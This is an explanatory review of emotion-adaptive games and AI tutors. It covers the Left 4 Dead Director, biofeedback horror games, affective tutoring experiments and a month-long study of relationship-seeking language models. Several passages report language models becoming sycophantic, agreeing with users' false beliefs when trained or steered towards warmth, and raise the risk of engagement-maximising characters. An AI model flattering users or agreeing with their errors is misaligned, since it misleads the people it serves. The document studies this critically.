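Bartsch and Hartmann summarise several theories of why people enjoy entertainment. According to mood management theory, people use it to reach cheerful states with balanced arousal, which makes horror hard to explain. In affective disposition theory, people enjoy seeing good things happen to characters they like and bad things to characters they dislike. This explains why people enjoy a happy ending, but not why the fear before it appeals to them.

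The main theory connecting the two is excitation transfer, from the psychologist Dolf Zillmann. A frightening scene raises the viewer's arousal. When the hero escapes, the viewer understands at once that the danger is over, but her body takes longer to calm down. The leftover arousal then strengthens her relief:

intensity of relief = response to the good outcome + arousal left over from the fear

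Suppose a player running from a monster has a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of 0.8. When she slams the door behind her, her valence might jump to 0.6 while her arousal only drops to 0.7. She would feel triumphant, whereas someone who had strolled to the same door would feel mildly content.

If the theory is right, people who were more frightened should enjoy a happy ending more and an unresolved one less, and their bodies should show leftover arousal. Hoffner tested this with children in two age groups, who watched a suspenseful programme with or without a resolution. As predicted, children who had felt worse during the programme enjoyed the resolved ending marginally more and the unresolved ending less, but the heart rate and skin temperature measurements did not support the theory. These children also enjoyed the programme as a whole more, whichever ending they saw, so some of the pleasure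 seems to come from the suspense itself.

Arousal alone doesn't guarantee enjoyment. Wirz (2022) had 133 people watch three or four episodes of a drama series that ended with or without a cliffhanger. The cliffhanger raised arousal, but people did not enjoy the series more or feel more eager to keep watching. Relief after fear is probably one source of enjoyment among several, and a game that only makes its players' hearts beat faster may not entertain them any better.

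### A game that paces its monsters

In *Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 horror game, four players fight through crowds of zombies to reach safety. GamesRadar's *The Making Of... Left 4 Dead* reports that the developers first wanted to script dramatic events at particular places, but quickly ran into problems. Michael Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* explains that when placement is fixed, players memorise where everything is and the suspense disappears. The developers therefore built the AI Director, a program that decides during play when and where monsters appear.

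Booth took the rhythm he wanted from *Counter-Strike*, an older shooting game in which quiet tension alternates with sudden fights. He thought constant combat was tiring and long inactivity boring. To produce a similar rhythm, the Director gives each player a number for "emotional intensity". The number rises when monsters injure the player, in proportion to the damage, and when the player collapses or a monster drags them off a ledge. It also rises when a monster dies nearby, by more the closer the monster was. It falls over time, except while monsters are attacking that player. The Director uses the highest of the four players' numbers to move through a cycle.

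| Phase | Monsters | The phase ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Build up | Full threat | Intensity crosses a peak threshold |
| Sustain peak | Full threat | 3 to 5 seconds have passed |
| Peak fade | Minimal threat | Intensity has fallen out of the peak range |
| Relax | Minimal threat | 30 to 45 seconds have passed, or the team has moved far enough ahead |

The peak fade phase lets players finish the current fight without using up their rest. After the relax phase, the cycle starts again.

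The Director has no emotion sensor. It infers intensity from events in the game, so it treats a player who is terrified of an empty corridor as calm. It also plans for the whole team, so three bored players may have to wait while the fourth recovers. Still, it follows a planned sequence of feelings, which many systems with sensors lack. Yannakakis and Melhart note that later games, including the *Far Cry* series, used similar directors. This popularity with developers is weak evidence of the Director's effect on players, because Booth does not report a comparison with a version without it.

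The biofeedback horror game *Nevermind* reads the player's heart rate and makes its scenes more disturbing as the player becomes more distressed, according to *Designing and Utilizing Biofeedback Games for Emotion Regulation*. Calming down makes progress easier. The game's designer, Erin Reynolds, wanted the entertainment to draw people into practising stress management (*Nevermind*, 2013).

*Left 4 Dead* therefore reduces the threat when intensity gets too high, while *Nevermind* amplifies distress until the player learns to control it. Amplification can become self-reinforcing. For example, *Development of Biofeedback Mechanisms in a Procedural Environment Using Biometric Sensors* (2013) describes a racing game, *Relax-To-Win*, in which calmer players go faster. A player who falls behind gets frustrated, which slows them down and frustrates them further.

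Heart rate also doesn't show whether a player is stressed by a frightening scene or by a level that is too hard, as MIT Technology Review's *Keep Calm and Play On* (2015) points out. Making the game scarier might suit a player who is reacting to the scene but drive away one who is struggling with the level.

### Characters that respond to the player

Game characters could do more to shape players' feelings, since a companion's voice or words can frighten and reassure without any change to the level. But Yannakakis and Melhart found that researchers mostly adapt a game's content and seldom use emotionally expressive characters to influence players. Language models have made such characters easier to build. *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how *ChatNPC* works, a companion from Bournemouth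 University and Sony that changes its dialogue according to the emotion in the player's spoken lines.

Software first turns the player's line into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the numbers for 28 emotions, and picks the closest match:

detected emotion = the emotion whose numbers are most similar to those of the line

Another component compares the current game situation with the previous one and adjusts the language model's instructions accordingly. A memory system retrieves relevant earlier exchanges. The language model receives all of this, along with the character's personality and details of the game's story, and writes a short reply. The companion might offer encouragement if the player sounds frustrated by a difficult fight, or celebrate if the player has just succeeded.

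The emotion classifier uses the player's text but not their tone of voice. The companion can respond to frustration with encouragement, but it has no target feeling for the player and does not plan emotional changes, such as from fear to relief.

Eighteen people tried *ChatNPC*, and all rated its emotional cues, coherence, human-likeness and personal relevance positively. Adjeisah and colleagues call this an initial pilot. They didn't compare it with a companion that lacked emotion detection, and a questionnaire about the character doesn't show what players felt.

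The replies also took 5 to 8 seconds, which the developers consider too slow for live play. *Left 4 Dead* sustains a peak for only 3 to 5 seconds, so a companion this slow might answer a player's cry of panic after the peak had passed. Such delays are common. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 papers, found response times of 2.6 to 15 seconds. It also lists cost, quality checks, age ratings, translation and synchronizing multiplayer games as obstacles to commercial use.

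One system in their review avoids the delay by using the language model before the game is released. The model writes each branch of dialogue in several emotional tones, and a simpler program chooses among them during play, learning from feedback in the conversation. Writers could read every line in advance, but players could no longer say anything they liked and get a newly written answer.

Freer conversation has not clearly made games more enjoyable. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, randomly assigned 130 people to two versions of a game about organising a campus festival. Players either wrote freely to characters that ran on GPT-4.1-mini or chose from preset options and got scripted answers. Ratings of the overall experience were 5.65 with the language model and 5.82 with the script, not a significant difference. Players felt more autonomous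 with the language model (d = 0.62), but found the game harder to use (d = −0.87) and trusted it less (d = −0.41).

The language-model version also required more mental effort in all seven of the game's tasks. Much of that effort may have come from composing messages, which the preset options made unnecessary, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the characters' intelligence. The characters also had no emotion detector. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more fluent character is more entertaining, especially when the player is fleeing a threat.

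### What controlled comparisons found

*Theories, methodologies, and effects of affect-adaptive games* (Croissant, Schofield and McCall, 2023) reviewed 26 experiments that compared a game that adapted to players' affect with one that did not. Seventeen found a significant positive effect and one found a significant negative effect. Eleven found no significant effect on at least some of their measures. The table shows eight of the 26. The sample sizes for the shooter and the horror game come from a later review, *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation* (Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca, 2025).

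| Game or adaptation, and its source of information | People | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics game, voice | 40 | No adaptation | Affect, estimated from voice | Medium positive effect |
| Multiplayer shooter, brain signals | 24 | No adaptation | Excitement from brain signals, rated enjoyment | Small positive effect |
| Survival horror, bodily signals | 24 | No adaptation | Rated experience | Large positive effect |
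| Difficulty, players' own reports | 66 | Fixed or steadily rising difficulty | Rated competence and other aspects of experience | Large positive effect |
| Story, players' behaviour | 294 | No adaptation | Rated experience | No significant effect |
| Character's dialogue, skin and muscle signals | 16 | No adaptation | Rapport with the character | No significant effect |
| Difficulty, bodily and brain signals | 50 | Manual, random and other adaptation | Rated experience | No significant effect |
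| Difficulty, heart and brain signals | 21 | Adaptation to performance | Flow and performance | Small negative effect |

A game can change players' emotions without making them enjoy it more. In an experiment by Negini and colleagues, adapting the difficulty to how much players' skin sweated greatly increased their physical arousal but had no effect on their ratings of the experience. The mathematics result has another limitation, because the game used the player's voice both to choose its adaptations and to measure whether they had worked. A player who started to sound happier would count as a success regardless of how they felt.

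The results look less favourable when the comparison game also adapts. Five of the experiments in the review included a version that adapted to something other than affect, such as performance, or let players adjust the difficulty themselves. Only one of the five found a benefit from adapting to affect, and it had nine participants. Three found no significant effect, and one found that adapting to affect was slightly worse. Much of the advantage over non-adaptive games may therefore come from setting the right difficulty, which a game can often do by counting the player's deaths.

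Most of these experiments were too small to show whether adapting to emotions improves entertainment. Croissant and colleagues calculated that the experiment with 50 people had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The interactive story experiment, with 294 people, had a 99 percent chance, so its result is more informative. The story adapted its plot to emotions inferred from players' choices, and people rated the experience about the same with or without adaptation.

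The game that asked players how bored or frustrated they were, and adjusted its difficulty to their answers, did well in comparison. This shows that a game can get a large benefit without solving the problem of detecting emotion. It doesn't show that asking is better than sensing, because the control versions did not adapt at all. By contrast, 16 of the 26 experiments used a measure of affect without checking whether it reflected the intended emotion in that game.

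Few experiments tested whether a game could produce a planned feeling. Lopes and colleagues examined 23 games that sensed the player's state and adapted to it. Twenty aimed to adjust difficulty and seven aimed at emotion, including five that did both. The closest match to a customised affect transition was the survival horror game in the table, which estimated valence and arousal from bodily signals and changed the layout, sounds, lighting effects, monsters and player's abilities. Its large positive effect is encouraging, but it is based on ratings from a small group.

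Biofeedback also did better in other horror experiments, mostly on measures of motivation or engagement. *Keep Calm and Aim for the Head* (Moschovitis and Denisova, 2022) presents *Caroline*, a game that adapts its difficulty to bodily data and encourages players to stay calm. *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025) reports that *Caroline* motivated players more than a non-adaptive version did. In *Fear as a Biofeedback Game Mechanic in Virtual Reality* (Houzangbe, Christmann and colleagues, 2018), players were more engaged when heart rate was fully integrated into the gameplay. Motivation and engagement are closer to enjoyment than a pulse reading is, but neither result shows that the game moved players through the intended feelings.

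### More hours, or more fun?

Croissant and colleagues do not include time played in their list of outcomes, although publishers have an obvious interest in it. In his slides, Booth gives replayability as a goal of *Left 4 Dead* and explains that a growing online community leads to continuing sales. Valve's *Replayable Cooperative Game Design* (2009) calls this approach "Entertainment as a Service".

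Playing time can be a useful sign of enjoyment, because nobody has to return to a dull game and returning is harder to fake than a polite rating. But people also return out of habit or because their friends need another player. In Klein and colleagues' frustration experiment, a sympathetic questionnaire kept people playing a deliberately dull game for longer, with no evidence that they found it more fun. A developer that rewarded an adaptive character for hours played could end up with one that is good at keeping people from leaving. This is a greater concern with companion apps.

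### Players who fool the sensor

Players can fake the emotional signals that a game measures, as people did with their voices for the Aalborg spaceship. For example, someone might breathe slowly to turn off the monsters in a horror game.

Designers can respond by making deliberate control part of the game. In *Nevermind*, slowing one's heart is the skill the game is meant to teach, so a player who does it on purpose is not cheating. Houzangbe and colleagues' result suggests that people can enjoy such a mechanic when it is central to the play. Designers can also keep the sensor's effect in the background. *Development of Biofeedback Mechanisms in a Procedural Environment Using Biometric Sensors* recommends using indirect signals for passive aspects of a game, partly because players cannot control them precisely enough for fast action. Hiding the mechanism makes it harder to fool, but players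 may then not know what they have agreed to.

The Director in *Left 4 Dead* is harder to exploit because it measures intensity from events that matter to the player. A team that wanted a rest could raise its measured intensity by letting the zombies hurt someone, but then it would have an injured player to look after.

### Whose story is it?

A game that becomes less frightening whenever a player is scared could remove the scene its author cared about most. If every player ends up at a comfortable level of tension, the game also loses the contrast between fear and relief. Authors may worry even more about language-model characters, which can reassure players when the script is meant to make them feel alone.

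A game can avoid part of this problem by adapting towards a sequence of feelings. It can add or hold back threats until each player has had a peak and a rest. *Apex of Fear*, a virtual reality horror game that Yannakakis and Melhart describe, uses bodily signals to follow a fear curve that its designers set in advance. The designers still decide the order of the feelings, and the game varies the events that produce them.

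Some events may need to stay fixed. Booth left the strongest monsters out of the Director's pacing because removing them changed the game's rhythm too much, so they can arrive when the team is already exhausted. The developers also chose the possible locations of weapons by hand, partly to tell a story through the scenery. A game could treat dialogue similarly, fixing what a character reveals but adapting how frightened the character sounds.

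## Does it help people learn?

A game succeeds if people enjoy it, but a lesson also has to teach students to do something they could not do before. Anyone designing a tutor that shapes feelings therefore needs to know which feelings go with learning, and these are not always pleasant.

### Why a good lesson can feel bad

The most widely cited account of feelings during difficult study is *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning*, by D'Mello and Graesser, two of AutoTutor's developers. In their account, a student who is engaged in a task becomes confused when she meets an impasse, such as a contradiction or an obstacle. If she works it out, she becomes engaged again. Otherwise she gets frustrated and, if the frustration lasts, bored.

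impasse resolved: engagement → confusion → engagement

impasse not resolved: engagement → confusion → frustration → boredom

Confusion seems to be unpleasant and moderately energetic, so a tutor that tried to keep valence high would try to remove it. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, argue that students often need it. Someone who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones might be confused by a simulation in which an elephant and a pebble land together. Her confusion draws her attention to something wrong in her understanding. On this account, she benefits from the thinking she then does, so confusion that she ignores or never resolves should not help her.

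D'Mello and Graesser suggest that there is a zone of optimal confusion, with limits on both the size of the discrepancy and the time spent on it:

noticeable < discrepancy < bewildering

long enough to prompt effort < time confused < long enough to frustrate

They have not quantified these limits, which probably depend on the student and the task. *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions* cites newer models in which a student's motivation affects how much difficulty she tolerates. Ten minutes of confusion might therefore be productive for one student and too much for another, which is a reason to customise the tutor's response.

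The evidence on boredom is clearer. Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010) compared students' feelings in three learning programs, using observers in the Philippines and students' own reports in the United States. Boredom tended to persist and went with poorer learning and problem behaviour, such as exploiting the program's hints to get answers. Frustration persisted less and had a weaker link with poor learning. These are correlations, and students may get bored because they are not learning. Still, they suggest that a tutor that reacts only to audible distress could miss the students who most need its attention, since bored students may be quiet.

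### Confusing students on purpose

To test whether confusion helps people learn, D'Mello, Graesser and their colleagues deliberately confused students in three experiments on scientific reasoning. Students discussed flawed research studies with two animated agents, a tutor called Dr. Williams and a fellow student called Chris. In some discussions, both agents gave correct opinions. In others, they contradicted each other or both gave wrong opinions, then asked the student to decide. The program corrected all the false information before the end. Two of the experiments had samples of 64 and 76 students, according to Mempowered, a website about memory and learning.

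Students were somewhat reluctant to admit that the contradictions confused them, but their answers to follow-up questions revealed more confusion than they reported. Those who were confused learned substantially more from the discussions with contradictions than from the ones without, while the other students learned about the same amount either way. The benefit extended to finding flaws in studies quite unlike the ones students had discussed.

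This is better evidence than a correlation, but the researchers randomly assigned contradictions, not confusion. The students who became confused may have been the ones paying attention, and they might have learned more from a disagreement for other reasons. In another experiment with the same weakness, the tutor told some students that their correct answers were wrong. These students learned more than students who received accurate feedback, but only if they reported being confused.

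Resolving the confusion also seems to matter. In another study, people read about devices such as doorbells and then tried to work out why one had failed. Afterwards they watched videos of their own faces and rated how confused they had been from moment to moment. People whose confusion rose and then fell as they partly solved the problem did better on a later comprehension test than people whose confusion kept rising. Again, people who understood the device better to begin with would have found it easier both to resolve their confusion and to do well on the test.

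None of these experiments shows that a tutor should lie to its students. The false information came with corrections and a full explanation afterwards, and a student who caught a tutor lying might stop trusting it when it was right. A tutor can cause the same kind of confusion honestly by presenting a surprising result or asking why a machine has stopped working.

### Do the feelings follow the predicted order?

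A tutor could use the model to predict what a student will feel next. If frustration usually follows confusion, for instance, it could step in before the frustration starts. Researchers often test such predictions with a statistic called L, which compares how often one feeling follows another with how common the second feeling is anyway:

L = [P(next | current) − P(next)] / [1 − P(next)]

A value of zero is supposed to mean that the current feeling makes no difference. But many researchers first delete repeats, so that three frustrated observations in a row count as one. Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, in *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, showed that this changes the value to expect by chance. Suppose there are four equally common feelings. Each makes up a quarter of the observations. After confusion, however, the next feeling cannot be confusion again,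 so each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of coming next:

L = (1/3 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) ≈ 0.11

In one study, D'Mello and Graesser reported an L of 0.06 for the move from confusion to frustration. They interpreted this as showing that the move was more likely than chance, but under the corrected standard it was less likely than chance.

Karumbaiah and colleagues then re-analysed twelve data sets from ten earlier publications. The table shows how often each of the model's six transitions occurred, compared with the corrected chance value.

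| Predicted transition | All data | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement to confusion | More than chance | More | Less |
| Confusion to engagement | No clear difference | More | Less |
| Confusion to frustration | Less than chance | Less | Less |
| Frustration to confusion | Less than chance | No clear difference | Less |
| Frustration to boredom | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
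| Boredom to frustration | Less than chance | No clear difference | Less |

Overall, only the move from engagement to confusion happened more often than expected by chance. In the American data, students also returned from confusion to engagement more often than chance, as the model predicts. None of the predictions held in the Philippines. The researchers cannot say why, since the two countries' schools differ in many ways and observers in each may have meant different things by "frustration".

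Observers may have missed some of what the model describes. For most of the data, they watched one student in a classroom for up to 20 seconds and then moved on to the next, sometimes returning minutes later. A student could get stuck, become frustrated and solve the problem between observations. By contrast, D'Mello and Graesser's students had judged their own feelings from video, often at 20-second intervals.

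The corrected chance value is also accurate only if all the feelings are equally common, but engagement made up between 37 and 78 percent of the observations. If students were engaged 70 percent of the time and spent 10 percent in each of the other three states, random changes would give an L of about 0.18 for engagement to confusion and −0.09 for confusion to frustration. With a cutoff of 0.11, the first change would look more likely than chance and the second less likely, even though both were random. Karumbaiah and colleagues mention later work on updating the formula. Their results show that the evidence for the predicted order was weak, but they don't establish a different order.

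A tutor should therefore not assume that a confused student is about to become frustrated. PyTutor's transition figures can't show whether confusion turns into frustration, because they measure only how pleasant a turn was, and both feelings are unpleasant. Karumbaiah and colleagues suggest looking at how feelings change after specific events in a lesson. This would also be more useful to a designer deciding what the tutor should do after a wrong answer.

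The re-analysis does not count against the experiments on induced confusion. Those tested whether confusion could lead to learning, whatever feeling came after it.

### What a tutor should aim for

Keeping students engaged with problems they can eventually solve is a more defensible target for a tutor than keeping them happy. The tutor would allow confusion while students are making progress and step in when they are stuck or bored. Happiness is a poor target because a tutor could achieve it by setting easy problems or praising wrong answers, and would treat useful confusion as a failure. Karumbaiah and colleagues report that engagement goes with better learning and boredom with worse learning in both the United States and the Philippines, while the results for confusion and frustration vary within each country.

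To do this, the tutor has to know how the work is going, because a student who is about to find the answer may frown in the same way as one who has run out of ideas. Students rarely name the feeling. D'Mello and Graesser found only one explicit statement of emotion, "I'm confused", in 1,167 responses to AutoTutor. Confused students gave other clues, such as slower, shorter answers with fewer words like "because".

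The best way to change how a learner feels may be to explain something. D'Mello and Graesser describe an experiment in which people read difficult, unfamiliar poems. Those who received the background they needed to understand a poem found it interesting, while those who did not found it confusing. A tutor could therefore turn confusion into interest by explaining, without expressing any emotion. However, explaining too early might remove the confusion before it prompts the learner to think.

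### A tutor that consoled its students

D'Mello, Graesser and their colleagues also built a supportive version of AutoTutor that responded to students' feelings. AutoTutor teaches subjects such as computer literacy by asking hard questions and helping students build an answer in conversation. The supportive version used the conversation and the student's posture and face to classify the student as bored, confused, frustrated or neutral. It was right about half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing.

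When the tutor detected a negative feeling, it offered encouragement and attributed the difficulty to the material or to itself. It might tell a confused student that the topic was confusing and that she would get it if she kept going. Its face and voice changed to match. Like the ordinary version, it chose hints and explanations based only on what the student seemed to know, so comparing the two versions tests the value of emotional support alone.

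In the main trial, 84 students used one version or the other for two half-hour sessions. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the supportive tutor in the second session, with an effect size (d) of about 0.7. They gained no clear advantage in the first session, and students who already knew more did not benefit. This may be because encouragement means more to people who are struggling, especially after they have struggled for a while.

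An effect of 0.7 is large for a few kind sentences. But it applies to one group of students in one of two sessions, and dividing 84 people by tutor and by prior knowledge leaves only about 20 in each group. The detector was wrong half the time, so students must often have received sympathy for feelings they did not have. The trial also had no version that offered the same encouragement at random moments, so weaker students may simply learn more from a kinder tutor, whether or not it detects their feelings.

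Some tutors use detected feelings to change the teaching. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman adapted ITSPOKE, which teaches physics through spoken conversation, to give extra help when a student sounded unsure. It did so even if the answer was right, because a hesitant correct answer may be a guess. Students learned more from this version than from the ordinary one, but only if they were often uncertain and so received more of the help. In a later evaluation, adapting to students' affect made them more successful at the task, although the benefit varied with gender, and adapting to two affective states worked no better than adapting to one. The tutor used the student's voice to judge what she understood, which supports learning more directly than improving her mood does.

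Karumbaiah and colleagues also collected data on what students felt. In the Philippines, 90 children used Ecolab, a program about food chains, and another 90 used a version with a companion that changed its manner according to how motivated they seemed. Observers judged the children with the companion to be engaged 67.5 percent of the time and frustrated 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 and 5.4 percent for the others. Both differences favour the companion, but they are small (d of about 0.26 and 0.28) and could easily arise by chance with this many children.

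### Cheerful teachers and curious companions

Many experiments test only whether students learn more from a teacher who displays emotion, without sensing the students' own emotions. In *Affect in Embodied Pedagogical Agents* (2015), Guo and Goh combined the results of earlier experiments and found moderate benefits for motivation, for remembering the material and for applying it to new problems. Such averages combine agents that differ in many ways, so they don't reliably predict whether a particular display will help.

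In *The Positivity Principle* (2021), Lawson, Mayer and colleagues had students watch a short statistics lecture in which the instructor acted happy, content, frustrated or bored. Students recognised whether the emotion was positive or negative. They found the positive instructors more engaging and credible, and said they paid more attention to them. Students with a positive instructor scored no higher in the first experiment, which tested them immediately, but did score higher in the second, which tested them after a delay.

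Liking changed in both experiments, but learning improved in only one. The delayed test matters more in education, because teachers want students to remember the material. But the experiments compared positive instructors with negative ones. Students may have learned less because an instructor seemed bored or annoyed, in which case a calm, neutral voice could work as well as a cheerful one. Most software tutors never seem bored, so making them cheerful may help less than these results suggest.

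Designers can also have an agent express a feeling that they want students to catch. Ceha (2021), in *Affective Expressions in Conversational Agents for Learning Environments*, tested a curious robot, a joking text chatbot and an expressive voice agent, each of which played a companion or a less knowledgeable peer. The results suggest that expressed curiosity, certain kinds of humour and expressive sounds can increase motivation. In the humour experiment, 58 people taught the chatbot about rocks. Friendly jokes increased their motivation and effort. Self-deprecating jokes also increased effort but made the task less enjoyable.

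Higher motivation doesn't guarantee better learning. Ceha reviewed earlier research and found that curious agents generally made learners more curious but did not always improve their learning. Some of those agents also differed from the comparison agent in several ways at once, so the agents' curiosity may not have caused the change. More motivated students might still learn more over a term if they spend longer on the subject, but researchers can't test that in a single session.

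### A mathematics tutor that watches the face

*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics tutor that reads a student's messages and watches the student through a webcam. It combines the two sources to judge whether the student feels positive, neutral or negative, then instructs a language model to challenge a student who feels positive and motivate one who feels negative. The paper's main text says in one place that the tutor should motivate neutral students, but in another that it should challenge them.

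The paper's main result, a gain of 23 percentage points, measures the quality of the tutor's replies rather than how much students learned. Kar and colleagues used a scoring model to compare each of the tutor's replies with a reference reply to the same student. The tutor's reply scored higher 59 percent of the time without the emotion instructions and 82 percent with them. A panel of language models also rated the replies on eight qualities, such as whether they located the student's mistake, and the overall score rose from 0.85 to 0.88. The 23-point gain depended on the wording of the instructions. With a longer, more detailed prompt, the tutor's reply scored higher 46 percent of the time, with or without the emotion instructions.

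In another test, Kar and colleagues found that giving a smaller model information about the student's emotion helped only when they also gave it a teaching strategy for responding. With the emotion information alone, the share of preferred replies fell from 28 to 21 percent. Adding the strategy raised it to 37 percent.

The researchers also tried MathBuddy with 30 people aged 15 to 55. Each person had two sessions of up to ten minutes, one on geometry and one on probability. The tutor used the detected emotions in one session and ignored them in the other. The results differ by what the researchers measured:

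| Outcome | With emotion instructions, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Learning | Tests taken before and after, but no scores reported |
| Rated experience | Generally higher average ratings |
| Positive facial expressions | Average duration of 1.14 seconds, up from 0.93 (d of about 0.24) |
| Emotion in written messages | No significant difference |

Kar and colleagues write that empathetic responses enhance learning, but without the test scores, their study supports only the claim that people had a somewhat better experience. Even the scores would have been hard to interpret, because people took a six-question test before the first session and another after the second. The researchers could have distinguished the effects of the two versions of the tutor only by comparing a few questions on each topic. The facial result is also fragile, because it is just under the usual cutoff for significance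 (p = 0.046) and is one of three such comparisons.

Participants later corrected the tutor's judgements of their feelings, 60 percent of which had been right. The tutor identified 98 percent of the negative messages but only 15 percent of the neutral ones, and 43 percent of the messages it labelled negative were not negative. This is largely because the program discards a neutral reading from one source whenever the other suggests an emotion.

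The tutor's prompt lists confusion as a negative emotion, alongside sadness and fear, so the tutor should motivate a confused student. It is also supposed to ask guiding questions. Combining the two could work well if the questions help the student resolve the confusion. But if encouragement replaced a useful question, the student would feel better and lose a chance to learn.

### When the pupil has had enough

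A trial in British classrooms measured learning properly but did not set out to test emotion. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 paper by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. When pupils got a mathematics question wrong on Eedi's website, 91 received a prewritten hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned either to a human tutor who wrote the messages or to LearnLM, a language model that Google trained for teaching, which drafted messages for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

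| Success rate | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils had to solve a new kind of problem without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points (d of about 0.13). The 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so LearnLM may have been no better than the tutors. Its advantage over the written hints is much more certain. But the new problem came in the next short unit, so the trial does not show how much pupils remembered months later.

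The tutors' edits show that LearnLM sometimes handled pupils' feelings poorly. The tutors changed 926 of its 3,617 drafts, and 44.3 percent of these changes (about 410, or one draft in nine) adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. The model kept asking pupils to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. One tutor said that pupils "just got frustrated" and then lost all interest in the question.

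Another 19.5 percent of the edits, or about 180 messages, changed the tone or personality, less than half as many as changed the pace. Tutors greeted pupils they had helped before, which the model could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions. They also removed emojis, which one tutor found "a bit fake". A tutor that recognised when to stop asking questions might help an impatient pupil more than one that asked them in a sympathetic voice.

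Tutors edited LearnLM's drafts for all the pupils who used it, so the trial measured the combined effect of the model and the tutors. It can't show how much the edits contributed, because no group received unedited drafts. It also can't show whether the tutors were right to relent. A few more minutes of annoying questions might have taught some pupils more, and the researchers acknowledge that tutors have to weigh the value of struggle against the risk that a pupil gives up.

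The trial has much less evidence on what pupils liked, because only 27 answered the survey. They rated the helpfulness of tutoring at 3.9 out of 5 and of written hints at 3.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But tutoring raised success on the second attempt at a question by more than 25 percentage points, so such a survey could badly understate how much a tutor had helped.

### What warmth can cost

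Training a tutor to sound kind may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They trained five language models to give warmer replies, then asked them questions with known answers, including general knowledge and medical questions. On average, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

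The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user's message expressed sadness, or about 12 more wrong answers per 100 messages. The gap was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The warm models were therefore less reliable when people most needed a correction.

To check whether the extra training itself had damaged the models, the researchers also trained some of them to be colder. The cold versions were about as accurate as the originals, which suggests that warmth was the cause. The warm models still did about as well as before on most standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. A developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem, because their questions don't involve a user who is sad or states a mistaken opinion.

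Sadness and false beliefs often occur together in tutoring. A pupil who needs help usually believes something wrong, and he may be upset if he has failed several times. Suppose he writes that he is useless at fractions and that he is sure 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5. A tutor that agreed with his sum would make him feel better only until someone else marked his work. An affective agent that became warmer whenever it detected distress would do so just when these errors were most likely.

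Tutors may be able to avoid much of this damage, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested particular ways of making a model warm, and other methods may do less. RLVER's empathy training barely affected its model's performance in mathematics, and in the Reddit experiments a warm reply could still point out the person's fault. But neither study tested how a model responds to an upset pupil who insists on a wrong answer.

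An AI tutor also has an advantage over a general chatbot, because its developer often knows the right answer in advance. LearnLM was given the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The human tutors who reviewed its edited drafts found only five factual errors in its 3,617 messages. The questions were in mathematics and had definite answers, and the trial did not vary the model's warmth. Still, the result suggests a sensible design in which the program checks the pupil's answer before responding to the pupil's feelings, and adjusts only its wording and pace to those feelings.

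Developers can test a tutor that responds to emotional tone by giving it the same wrong answer in a neutral message, a sad one and an angry one. The tone of the correction may reasonably differ, but the tutor should identify the mistake every time.

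## What do weeks of use do to people?

Most experiments on expressive agents run for one or two sessions, which is too short to show whether a pleasant effect lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a language model for a month and controlled how strongly it tried to befriend them. The researchers measured how much participants liked the model, how they felt before and after a chat, and how their mental and social health changed over the month.

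### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Relationship-seeking is behaviour by an AI that invites a social bond. In this trial it included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. A developer can give a model written instructions to behave this way, but a user can undo them by telling it to act more like a tool, so Kirk and colleagues altered the model internally.

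A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding in each pair. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector is added or subtracted. At 0, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1 it is warmest, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

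In a separate test, 297 people perceived the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 to 88.6 percent across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. People who got a warmer AI therefore probably also got a more agreeable one, and the effects of warmth and agreeableness can't be fully separated in this trial.

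The main sample was 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. People talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second sample of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

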